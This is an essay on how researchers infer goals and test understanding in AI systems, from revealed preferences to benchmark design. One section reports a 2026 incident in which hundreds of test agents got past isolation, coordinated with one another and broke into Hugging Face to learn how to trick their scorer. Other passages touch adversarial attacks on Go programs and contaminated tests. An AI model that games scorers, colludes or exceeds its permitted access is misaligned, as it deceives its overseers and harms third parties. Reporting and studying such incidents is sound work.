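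Understanding and agency are harder to separate in a system that has to pursue its goals in unfamiliar conditions. An agent that repairs software it has never seen needs to work out what would happen if it changed a particular line, and that is part of understanding the program. Chai and Railton argue that in the natural world intelligence and agency evolved together, because an animal that acts finds out whether its expectations were right. A language-model agent can learn from a failed test in the same way, at least for as long as it keeps its notes. A thermostat also gets feedback when the room warms up, but it doesn't learn from it because it has no expectations to correct.

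## Can a system's goals be read from its choices?

The obvious way to find out what a system aims for is to watch what it chooses. Economists have long studied people this way, without having to ask them what they prefer. If a shopper takes an apple when she could have had a pear for the same price, she presumably prefers apples.

### From choices to a ranking

The inference becomes more useful when several choices are consistent. If the shopper takes A over B, B over C and A over C, we can rank the three and give them numbers, say 3, 2 and 1, so that she always takes the option with the higher number. Economists call these numbers a utility function. If she takes C over A instead, no numbers will work, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

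How much this consistency shows depends on the number of options. Three options make three pairs, and there are eight ways to choose from them, only two of which go round in a circle. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would therefore look consistent three times in four. With ten options there are 45 pairs, and the chance that coin tosses produce a ranking falls to

$$\frac{10!}{2^{45}}\approx\frac{1}{9.7\text{ million}}.$$

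Consistency over many options rules out random choice, but it doesn't show that the system cares about anything. A program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet is also completely consistent.

### Opposite goals, same choices

Reading preferences from choices also assumes that the chooser is good at getting what she wants. A man who lights another cigarette may want it more than he wants to quit, or he may want to quit and fail. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish such cases. They divide a chooser into a goal *R*, which gives each action in each situation a value, and a planner *p*, which turns the goal into choices. An observer sees only the resulting pattern of choices, *π* = *p*(*R*).

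Suppose a chess program can play move A, which its evaluation function scores at −5, or move B, which it scores at 0. It plays B. At least three descriptions fit this choice.

| Goal | Value of A | Value of B | How the program pursues the goal | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To win | −5 | 0 | Picks the highest value | B |
| To lose | +5 | 0 | Picks the lowest value | B |
| None | 0 | 0 | Plays B whatever the values | B |

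The second program's goal is to lose, but it always chooses the worst move for that goal. It would make the same move as the first in every position, so watching more games wouldn't help an observer tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if the observer knew what a system would do in every possible situation, any goal could still be matched with some planner, or way of turning goals into choices, that would produce the same behavior.

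The natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation, and a program that always fails at losing seems needlessly complicated. But it is hardly more complicated than the first, since its description only needs two extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanations most people would find reasonable, in which a person has certain goals and certain weaknesses, are actually more complex than empty ones like the third row. (How simple a description is depends on the language someone writes it in, so they state these results for "reasonable" computer languages, and nobody has an agreed definition of those.)

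They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. People clearly make such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. With a chess engine, we can also use its history, since its programmers built it to win and discarded the versions that lost. History helps less with a language model, because training rewarded it for several things, including predicting text, pleasing the people who rated its answers and passing tests. Looking inside a program could show whether it contains the two minus signs, but someone would still have to decide which part of it is the goal.

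Different goals can also produce the same choices in a more ordinary way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with an unwanted goal may behave well because good behaviour is useful to it. Good behaviour is weaker evidence about a system's goals when the system is more capable.

### Moving the cheese

An experimenter can do more than watch, because she can change what a system's actions lead to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents, roughly, as systems that would choose differently if their actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting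 the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

and if it heads left the chance is 0.30. So it heads right, but so would a mouse that simply likes turning right.

Now the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. Heading left succeeds 70% of the time. The mouse will change direction if it was after the cheese, but not if it likes turning right.

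The same reasoning excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not grow if the pipe were wider. It also excludes a thermostat, which would still switch on the heater whenever the room was cold, even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say much the same about systems that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to a new environment, but the finished network usually doesn't, because it no longer changes.

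That verdict fits language models less well, because although the numbers inside them stay fixed after training, they can read about a change and act on it. GPT-6 Astra had to find out what each control did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, so if someone had swapped two controls beforehand, it would presumably have pressed different ones to reach the same place. By this test it seems to be an agent, at least while it is playing.

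Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies when the cheese moves, because a mouse that hated cheese and always chose the worst way of avoiding it would change direction too.

### Better than chance

The mouse experiment gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of degree. The measure is how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The system need not pursue the goal well. For each level of success, the method takes the most random behaviour that would achieve that level, then uses whichever of these behaviours best predicts the actual choices.

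Suppose there are two options, one better for the goal, and the system picks the better one with probability *p*. The score in bits is

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the system picks the better option 50% of the time, knowing its goal doesn't help predict its choices, and the score is 0. At 75%, a forecaster who gives the better option a 75% chance does slightly better than one who gives each option a 50% chance, and the score is 0.19. At 100%, a forecaster who knows the goal can predict every choice, and the score is 1.

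A system that always picks the worse option also scores 1. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because constant failure is as unlikely to be an accident as constant success. They suggest an optional minus sign to tell the two apart. The sign would distinguish a system that wins from one that loses, but it would not show whether a winning system wants to win or wants to lose and always errs.

The score rises with the number of options per choice and the number of choices. A chess player who always finds the single best of 35 moves scores about 5.1 bits a move, or 205 bits in 40 moves. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off scores at most 1 bit a decision, but it makes so many decisions in a winter that its total would soon exceed the chess player's. A higher total is therefore more evidence that the choices serve the goal, but it does not show that the agent is more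 sophisticated.

A high score can also come from habit. If the cheese were always on the right, a mouse that just liked turning right would score a full bit, and only moving the cheese would reveal the habit. When nobody knows what the goal is, MacDermott and colleagues search a set of candidate goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. The answer depends on which goals are in the set, since "being on the right" would predict that mouse's choices perfectly.

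### Does it depend on who is looking?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition by MacDermott and colleagues on conceptual and technical grounds. It finds that detecting goals in a network's inner activity is also difficult, because researchers need a way to distinguish goals from everything else. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

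David Abel and colleagues argued in 2025 that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. For example, Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only when they include its designers. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that agency would then belong to the perspective and not to the system. That doesn't quite follow. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are objective facts once someone has named the frame. Similarly, an observer can get a definite score if she specifies where the system ends and which goal she is testing for, though she still needs a good reason for choosing that frame.

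Kagan and colleagues look for a condition that depends only on how a system processes information. In their first class of systems, the output simply follows the present input, perhaps scaled up or down, as in a basic thermostat. Systems in the second class transform the input more thoroughly and may remember earlier inputs, but they always follow the same rule. In the third class, the rule itself changes in response to what the system has done:

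$$T_{t+1}=G(T_t,R_t),$$

where *T* is the rule, *R* is the output and *G* describes how the output changes the rule. They argue that agency requires the third class but may require much more. That caution is wise, because their own example of the third class is an electronic component that adjusts its sensitivity to its recent activity, and few people would ask what it wants.

Whether a system meets the condition also depends on the choice of frame. A language model follows a fixed rule if the text it reads counts as its input. But if its notes count as part of the system, its response to the next input depends on what it wrote earlier, which looks more like the third class.

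### Do language models try their best?

The experiments that are easiest to interpret give a model a goal and see how hard it works towards it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability, since a model can do badly because it isn't able to do better. They defined goal-directedness as

$$\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities}-\text{random result}}.$$

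A model scores 0 if it acts at random and 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it fails the task.

The models built towers from virtual blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to make the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but the measurements were typically off by about 10%, so it made sense to average several. The researchers also separately had each model estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would have been if it had estimated every height in the main task as accurately as it did there.

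With three blocks, a random pair adds up to 15 centimetres on average and the tallest pair to 16.25. Suppose a model's skill at measuring would let it average 16.2, but its towers average 15.9. Its gain over a random pair is 0.9 centimetres out of a possible 1.2, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

In the other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and sometimes had to build the towers too. Each building action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and a distracting passage from Wikipedia had a 20% chance of appearing. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks. Most fell short of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to fall slightly short when the task involved measuring. Models often took too few measurements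 when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only a little.

Everitt and colleagues interpret the shortfall as unwillingness to use an ability, but it could also reflect an inability to combine several abilities, which the separate tests don't measure. They report that the shortfall differs from the general decline in performance on longer texts, which rules out one version of this alternative but not all of them. They also couldn't test models trained to reason at length, because these often made up the results of their own actions. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the results are a poor guide to how persistent the newest models are.

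### Preferences nobody assigned

In the block experiments the goal came from the researchers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences that nobody had deliberately given the models. They analysed models' choices across many scenarios and tested whether a single utility function could account for them. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they used a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the value of each outcome as varying around an average *μ* with a spread *σ*, and predicts that the model will choose A over B with probability

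$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a distance into a probability. Suppose the averages for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the spreads make the denominator 1. The model should then choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% of the time, and A over C 98% of the time. The first two figures fix the third, so a good fit over many pairs is a real test.

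The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on the same method, treats this as the key finding. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models are developing coherent values as they grow, not just parroting opinions.

Critics object that a model's answers can shift with the wording of a question or the order of the options. If a model picks whichever outcome comes first 90% of the time, researchers who ask every question in both orders and average the answers will get 50% for each outcome. They may conclude that the model is indifferent, when its answers had nothing to do with the outcomes. Wording affects people too. They are more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate, but we don't conclude that they have no preference about surviving. The objection is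 serious when rewording a question changes the answers as much as changing the outcomes does.

Consistent answers could also come from accurately predicting what most people would say, rather than from values. Such predictions would be fairly consistent, and a larger model would make them better. A model also may not act to bring about the outcome its answers favor, even when it has the tools to do so.

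### The model or the character?

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, has argued that we should think of a language model as playing a character. It has learned from text by countless people, so it can continue a conversation as a helpful assistant or as a villain, and the goals we notice belong to the character. One of his examples is a game of twenty questions in which the model answers yes or no to questions about an object it has supposedly chosen. If the player asks what the object was and regenerates the reply several times, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, which suggests that it never settled on one.

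If Shanahan is right, a study of a model's preferences may describe only the character it plays by default. Researchers could check by telling the model to play a different character, such as a miser. If it then starts to prefer money to everything else, its earlier preferences belonged to the default character. Preferences that survived every change of character would be much more likely to be the model's own.

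Still, the comparison with an actor can mislead. An actor who plays Macbeth has aims of her own, such as keeping her job, and Shanahan doesn't suppose that the model has any such aims behind the part. If training makes the same character appear in nearly every conversation, it makes little practical difference whether we attribute the goals to the character or to the system. A character with access to real tools can also have real effects, and Shanahan has warned that a system that only plays at wanting to survive could do as much harm as one that really wanted to.

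### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most or all of the agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks in which an agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

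OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes instead that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

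The agents' beliefs are part of the evidence about their goals. They already had a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they thought the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. Many were also sure that their task was impossible, so looking for a proper solution made little sense to them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. An observer who knew this but didn't know what the agents believed would have found it much harder to see why they wanted information about the scorer.

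The rest comes largely from the agents' written reasoning. METR had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
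| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two reasons, so for most of them joining the attack was consistent with either aim. The AI analysis classified the scorer as the main motive of about 60% and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive of about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. It relied for much of its analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

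Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a choice, but there is some reason to trust it here. Redwood Research's web version of the report (2026) notes that the agents were eager to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning.

The agents' willingness to risk their own tasks is better evidence of their goals than what they said. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks in order to get information for the others, though several of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. One agent promised to take such a risk, then tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently went ahead only after another agent pressed it to keep its word. Another prepared an experiment that might have helped the group, but deleted it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own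 task too high. These choices suggest that the agents gave some weight to helping one another, though at least one gave more weight to its own task.

Other explanations remain possible. One reader discussing the report on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, blamed the impossible tasks, which left an agent with nothing to try except cheating. That may explain why the agents started to cheat, but not what they hoped to find at Hugging Face. Another reader noticed parallels with a short story in which agents press each other to make sacrifices. The parallels fit Shanahan's view, which is compatible with METR's because a character in such a story could also want to trick a scorer. A simpler explanation is that many agents did what the others were doing. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. One agent recognised that the attack went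 beyond its task, then wrote "peers doing it. We should continue."

The mouse experiment suggests how researchers could tell these explanations apart. They would put new copies of the agents in the same situation and change one thing at a time.

| Possible aim | Change to make | Result to expect if this was the aim |
|---|---|---|
| To trick the scorer | Tell the agents that it checks only the flag | Far fewer join |
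| To find solutions | Tell them that Hugging Face has none | Far fewer join |
| To help other agents | Tell them that the others have all finished | Fewer join |
| To do what the others do | Show them a group that refuses | Most refuse |

METR could not run any of these tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training. Investigating that question might have provided evidence from outside the agents' choices, which is the kind required by Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

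## How should tests of understanding be built?

Clever Hans, a horse who tapped out answers with his hoof, became famous in Berlin in 1904. He seemed able to do sums, give dates, read, spell and pick the wrong note out of a chord. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing each of these abilities both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. For the sums, Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total.

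| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Find a written word | All 14 | None of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count balls | All 8 | None of 8 |

Hans also had to see the questioner. With large blinders on, he was right 89% of the time when the questioner was visible and 6% of the time when the questioner was hidden. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort from them can't explain the failures. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners were unknowingly cueing Hans. They bent forward slightly after asking, which started him tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped him.

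Less careful tests had made it look as if Hans didn't need to see anyone. Von Osten first supplied blinders so small that Hans could often peer round them. Hans got 24% right in the 25 trials where the questioner was definitely hidden, and 72% right in the 39 where nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as hidden, which raised the score for hidden trials from 24% to 53%.

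Von Osten also believed that Hans could hear questions that von Osten thought but didn't say aloud. When he blocked the sound these questions supposedly made, Hans got 95% of the answers wrong, and when he let it through, Hans got every answer right. Pfungst couldn't reproduce this, and Hans answered him just as well when he hadn't even thought the question. Von Osten had presumably unknowingly given Hans cues that fitted his theory. Someone testing a chatbot can make a similar mistake by rephrasing a question until the chatbot gives the right answer.

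### How much a pass is worth

Hans gave many right answers, but he would have given most of them whether or not he could count. By Bayes' rule, passing a test supports a claim of understanding only to the extent that the system would probably have failed if a rival explanation were true.

Suppose the odds that a system understands something are even, and the only alternative is that it uses a shortcut. On the first test, 90% of systems that understand would pass, but so would 60% of those using the shortcut. A second test is harder to pass by the shortcut, with pass rates of 80% and 10%. If the system passes the first test, the odds become

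$$1\times\frac{0.9}{0.6}=1.5,$$

which is a probability of 60%. The second test then gives

$$1.5\times\frac{0.8}{0.1}=12\ \text{ for a pass,}\qquad 1.5\times\frac{0.2}{0.9}=\frac13\ \text{ for a failure.}$$

Passing both tests raises the probability to 92%, and failing the second lowers it to 25%. Most of the evidence comes from the second test, since passing it alone would raise the probability to 89%.

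The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that among systems of the same kind, passing one doesn't make passing the other more likely. If the second test only reworded the first, so that every system that passed one passed both, the probability would stay at 60%. The pass rates are also guesses. If 40% of shortcut users could pass the second test, the probability after two passes would be 75% instead of 92%, so it makes sense to try several values.

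Even a new question can be easy to answer by a shortcut. Vafa told the Harvard Gazette about one that language models answer correctly, although they presumably haven't seen it before. Someone wants to balance a marble on top of a beach ball on top of a stove pot on top of grass, and asks what order to put them in. The question already contains the answer, so a system could pass by reversing the list, without any grasp of physics. A better test would be to name the four things in a random order and ask how to stack them.

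### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers often ask for definitions because a pupil who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time, so a few questions will reveal it.

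Let *f* be an interpretation of a concept, which labels each possible example as right or wrong, and let *f*\* be the correct one. If *F* is the set of interpretations that people actually have, a set of questions *S* is enough to test a person when

$$f\in F\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\text{ for every }x\in S\ \Rightarrow\ f=f^*.$$

A person who misunderstands the concept will get at least one exam question wrong. But a language model may misunderstand it in ways no person does, and then it can pass the exam without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

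Researchers tested whether seven models could apply concepts they could define, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had the definition right, it still misclassified about 27.5% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It also failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, or to edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

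One objection is that giving a definition is too weak a test even for people. We might not believe that a student understands the quadratic formula until she has used it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by requiring models to classify several examples correctly as well. With this stricter requirement, later performance was only modestly better. Another objection is that the tasks may be too hard for people too. Their reply to this is weaker, because they point to mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make but don't report how people scored on the same questions. Some questions were about whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and people who can define the bias might well disagree about whether a post shows it.

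The formal definition of a potemkin is also too strict, since it counts any wrong answer after a passed exam, and a person who understands haikus can still miscount a syllable. The error rates are more informative than the existence of errors, and they are high for models that define the concepts almost perfectly. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so the test needs repeating on newer ones. The design is still good for language models, because definitions are common in the text they learn from, and they could produce most of them from memory.

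### From orbits to forces

Using a concept to label examples is fairly similar to defining it. A more demanding test gives the system a different task that depends on the same underlying facts. For example, Kepler could predict a planet's position, but Newton's laws also gave the force on it, and someone who understands orbits in Newton's way should be able to work out either one from the other.

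Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. (On a scale called R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, it scored above 0.9999.) They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The right formula is

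$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

with the two masses on top and the square of the distance below. The researchers repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't even mention distance.

As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that predicts each force from the most similar cases it has seen. The search then found Newton's law in all five samples. This shows the search works, though the control received facts that the network had to infer from the orbits.

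In the same study, a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello almost always predicted a legal next move, but tests of what it carried over to new tasks suggested that it tended to lump together different boards with the same legal moves. Its earlier training still helped when Vafa and colleagues trained it further to say which colour had more tiles. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network trained from scratch. Because transfer can be partial, a test should measure how much there is.

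In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure with orbits to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, so at the start of training the labels for neighbouring positions were no more related than those for distant ones. The network recovered only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute a force. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as plain numbers, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then used probes to find out what its inner activity contained.

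| Past positions the network could use | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | More accurate |

With a long view, the network seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions, it represented the force. The reason is visible in the approximate rule for the next position,

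$$\mathbf r_{\text{next}}\approx 2\,\mathbf r_{\text{now}}-\mathbf r_{\text{before}}+\mathbf a\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where **a** is the planet's acceleration and Δ*t* is the time between observations. A network that sees two positions has to work out the acceleration to predict well, and the acceleration depends directly on the force. By allowing it only two positions, the researchers had made the problem one that Newton's method suits.

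Their setup was simpler than the original, and a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. But the network with the less Newtonian representation predicted better, which is a serious warning about tests of prediction. A better way to tell the two networks apart would be to give the planet a sudden push halfway through its orbit. The positions before and after the push would lie on different ellipses, so a network that fitted one curve to all of them should predict badly, while one that worked from the latest two positions should recover almost immediately.

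### Harder versions of the same puzzle

Making a puzzle longer is another way to separate a general method from remembered answers. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The same short procedure works for any number of disks, but *n* disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255.

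Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to language models trained to reason in writing, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on large enough puzzles, starting at seven or eight disks for Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning. Giving them the procedure in the prompt barely helped.

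In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025), who credits most of the writing to the language model Claude Opus, objected that the models were running out of room for their answers, or stopping because they expected to. A model might write, for example, that the pattern continues and that it will stop to keep the answer short. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though he ran only a small number of trials.

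The largest puzzles did need answers longer than the models could write. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens, or small pieces of text, per move, 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But eight disks would take only about 2,550, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40, long before the end, and they removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a retest of Hanoi in which no answer ran out of room, also concludes that length limits were not the main cause.

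A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the pattern either. If a model solves 95% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, and is equally likely to make an error on every move, it should solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves (0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66). DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2%. So something got worse as the puzzle grew, perhaps the model's ability to keep track of the disks.

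Lawsen's programs are weaker evidence of understanding than they look, because programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi are standard textbook exercises, and a model could pass by remembering one. A small change to the rules would test both sides' explanations. If disks could move only between neighbouring pegs, three disks would need 26 moves, which is short enough for anyone to write out, and the usual three-disk solution would break the new rule on its first move. This variant has also appeared in print, so it would help to invent some less familiar rules too.

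### An opponent who looks for weaknesses

A program can search directly for another system's failures, while an examiner has to guess where they might be. The best-known case is KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, even though amateurs could easily beat the opponent. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo responded too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

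Ordinary games had not revealed this weakness. KataGo's record was excellent evidence that it could beat people who play in the usual ways, but someone who understood when stones are safe would not repeatedly lose a huge group like this.

Its developers then added such positions to its training, which helped against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: training the program repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents.

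The contest was arguably unfair to KataGo. The attacker practised for a vast number of games against a program that couldn't learn from them, and nobody has ever trained an opponent like that against a human champion. People have blind spots too; Kramnik once overlooked a mate in one. That is a good reason not to conclude that KataGo understands nothing about Go. But a human champion who lost to the ring trick would watch for it in the next game. A fairer test would therefore let both players learn between games and count how many they lost before they stopped falling for it.

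### New games and the question of credit

Interactive games that a system has never seen, like those in ARC-AGI-3, are hard to pass from memory. On ARC Prize's standard software, the best score by a leading model rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. These tests become less useful once developers know what they look like, because developers can then train systems on similar games. A fair check would use new games with different kinds of rules, made by designers who had not worked on the first set.

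Very different performances can also produce the same average score. Because the scoring squares a system's efficiency, a system that took 26% more actions than the human baseline on every level would score about 63%. A system that matched the baseline on 63% of equally weighted levels and completed none of the rest would get the same score. The first would have grasped nearly all the games but played them a bit inefficiently, while the second would have failed to work out more than a third of the levels. We need the results for each level to tell these cases apart.

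With OpenAI's own supporting software, Astra scored 99.9%. The extra 37.2 points come from the model and the software working together, so there may be no single right way to divide the credit between them. The points don't measure what the software understands, since it wouldn't play at all without a model.

A test can examine what each part of a system contributes. Together, Hans and his questioner could add numbers, but the questioner did all the arithmetic, as Pfungst showed by keeping the answer from the questioner. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's software contains solutions to the games, so it is more like a notebook than a questioner who knows the answers. But software that people build for one particular game may contain their understanding of that game. Researchers could put a much weaker model into the same software, and also try the software on games its builders had never seen.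 If the weaker model still failed and Astra still did well on the new games, Astra would deserve most of the credit for working out the rules.

Shojaee and colleagues take a stricter view of outside help. They compare a model with tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. That is a good reason to ban aids that supply the skill being tested, such as a program that does integrals, but not to ban paper. A student who has to do everything in her head may fail because she can't remember the earlier steps.

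### Faulty questions

A test can also mislead because some of its questions have no solution. In one of Shojaee and colleagues' puzzles, models had to get pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless her own agent was also there. Lawsen pointed out that this is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the models had received a zero for not solving those cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticises the same flaw. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, and noted that the models had mostly started failing at three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

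Faulty questions can make a good system look bad or a bad one look good. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems in which a system repairs software and automatic tests check the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, the tests rejected correct repairs. If those tests rejected every correct repair except the original programmer's, a system that worked out a different correct repair for every problem would score only about 84%.

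OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A system that remembers the original repair can pass a faulty test that a competent system new to the problem would fail, so a pass can be evidence against understanding. Suppose a system is equally likely to have worked out the repair or remembered it, and that 30% of systems that work it out pass, compared with 90% of those that remember it. A pass then lowers the probability that the system worked it out from 50% to 25%.

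### When failure says little

Sometimes a system fails a test because something stops it from showing what it knows. Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone knows or can work out, from *performance*, what they do on a given occasion. A person can understand multiplication but be unable to multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head.

Researchers who study animals have learned to look for such obstacles. Gibbons once seemed much worse than other apes at pulling in food with a string. In the 1960s Benjamin Beck noticed that their hands, which are suited to swinging from branches, made it hard to pick up a string from a flat surface. When he raised the strings, the gibbons did well. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone recommends similar care with machines, including giving people and machines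 comparable limits and ways to answer. For example, people call some pictures meaningless static while an image-recognition program confidently names an object in them. This difference may be shallower than it looks, because the program has to choose from a list of labels and people may say anything. When researchers gave people labels to choose from and asked which one the machine had picked, people did better than chance.

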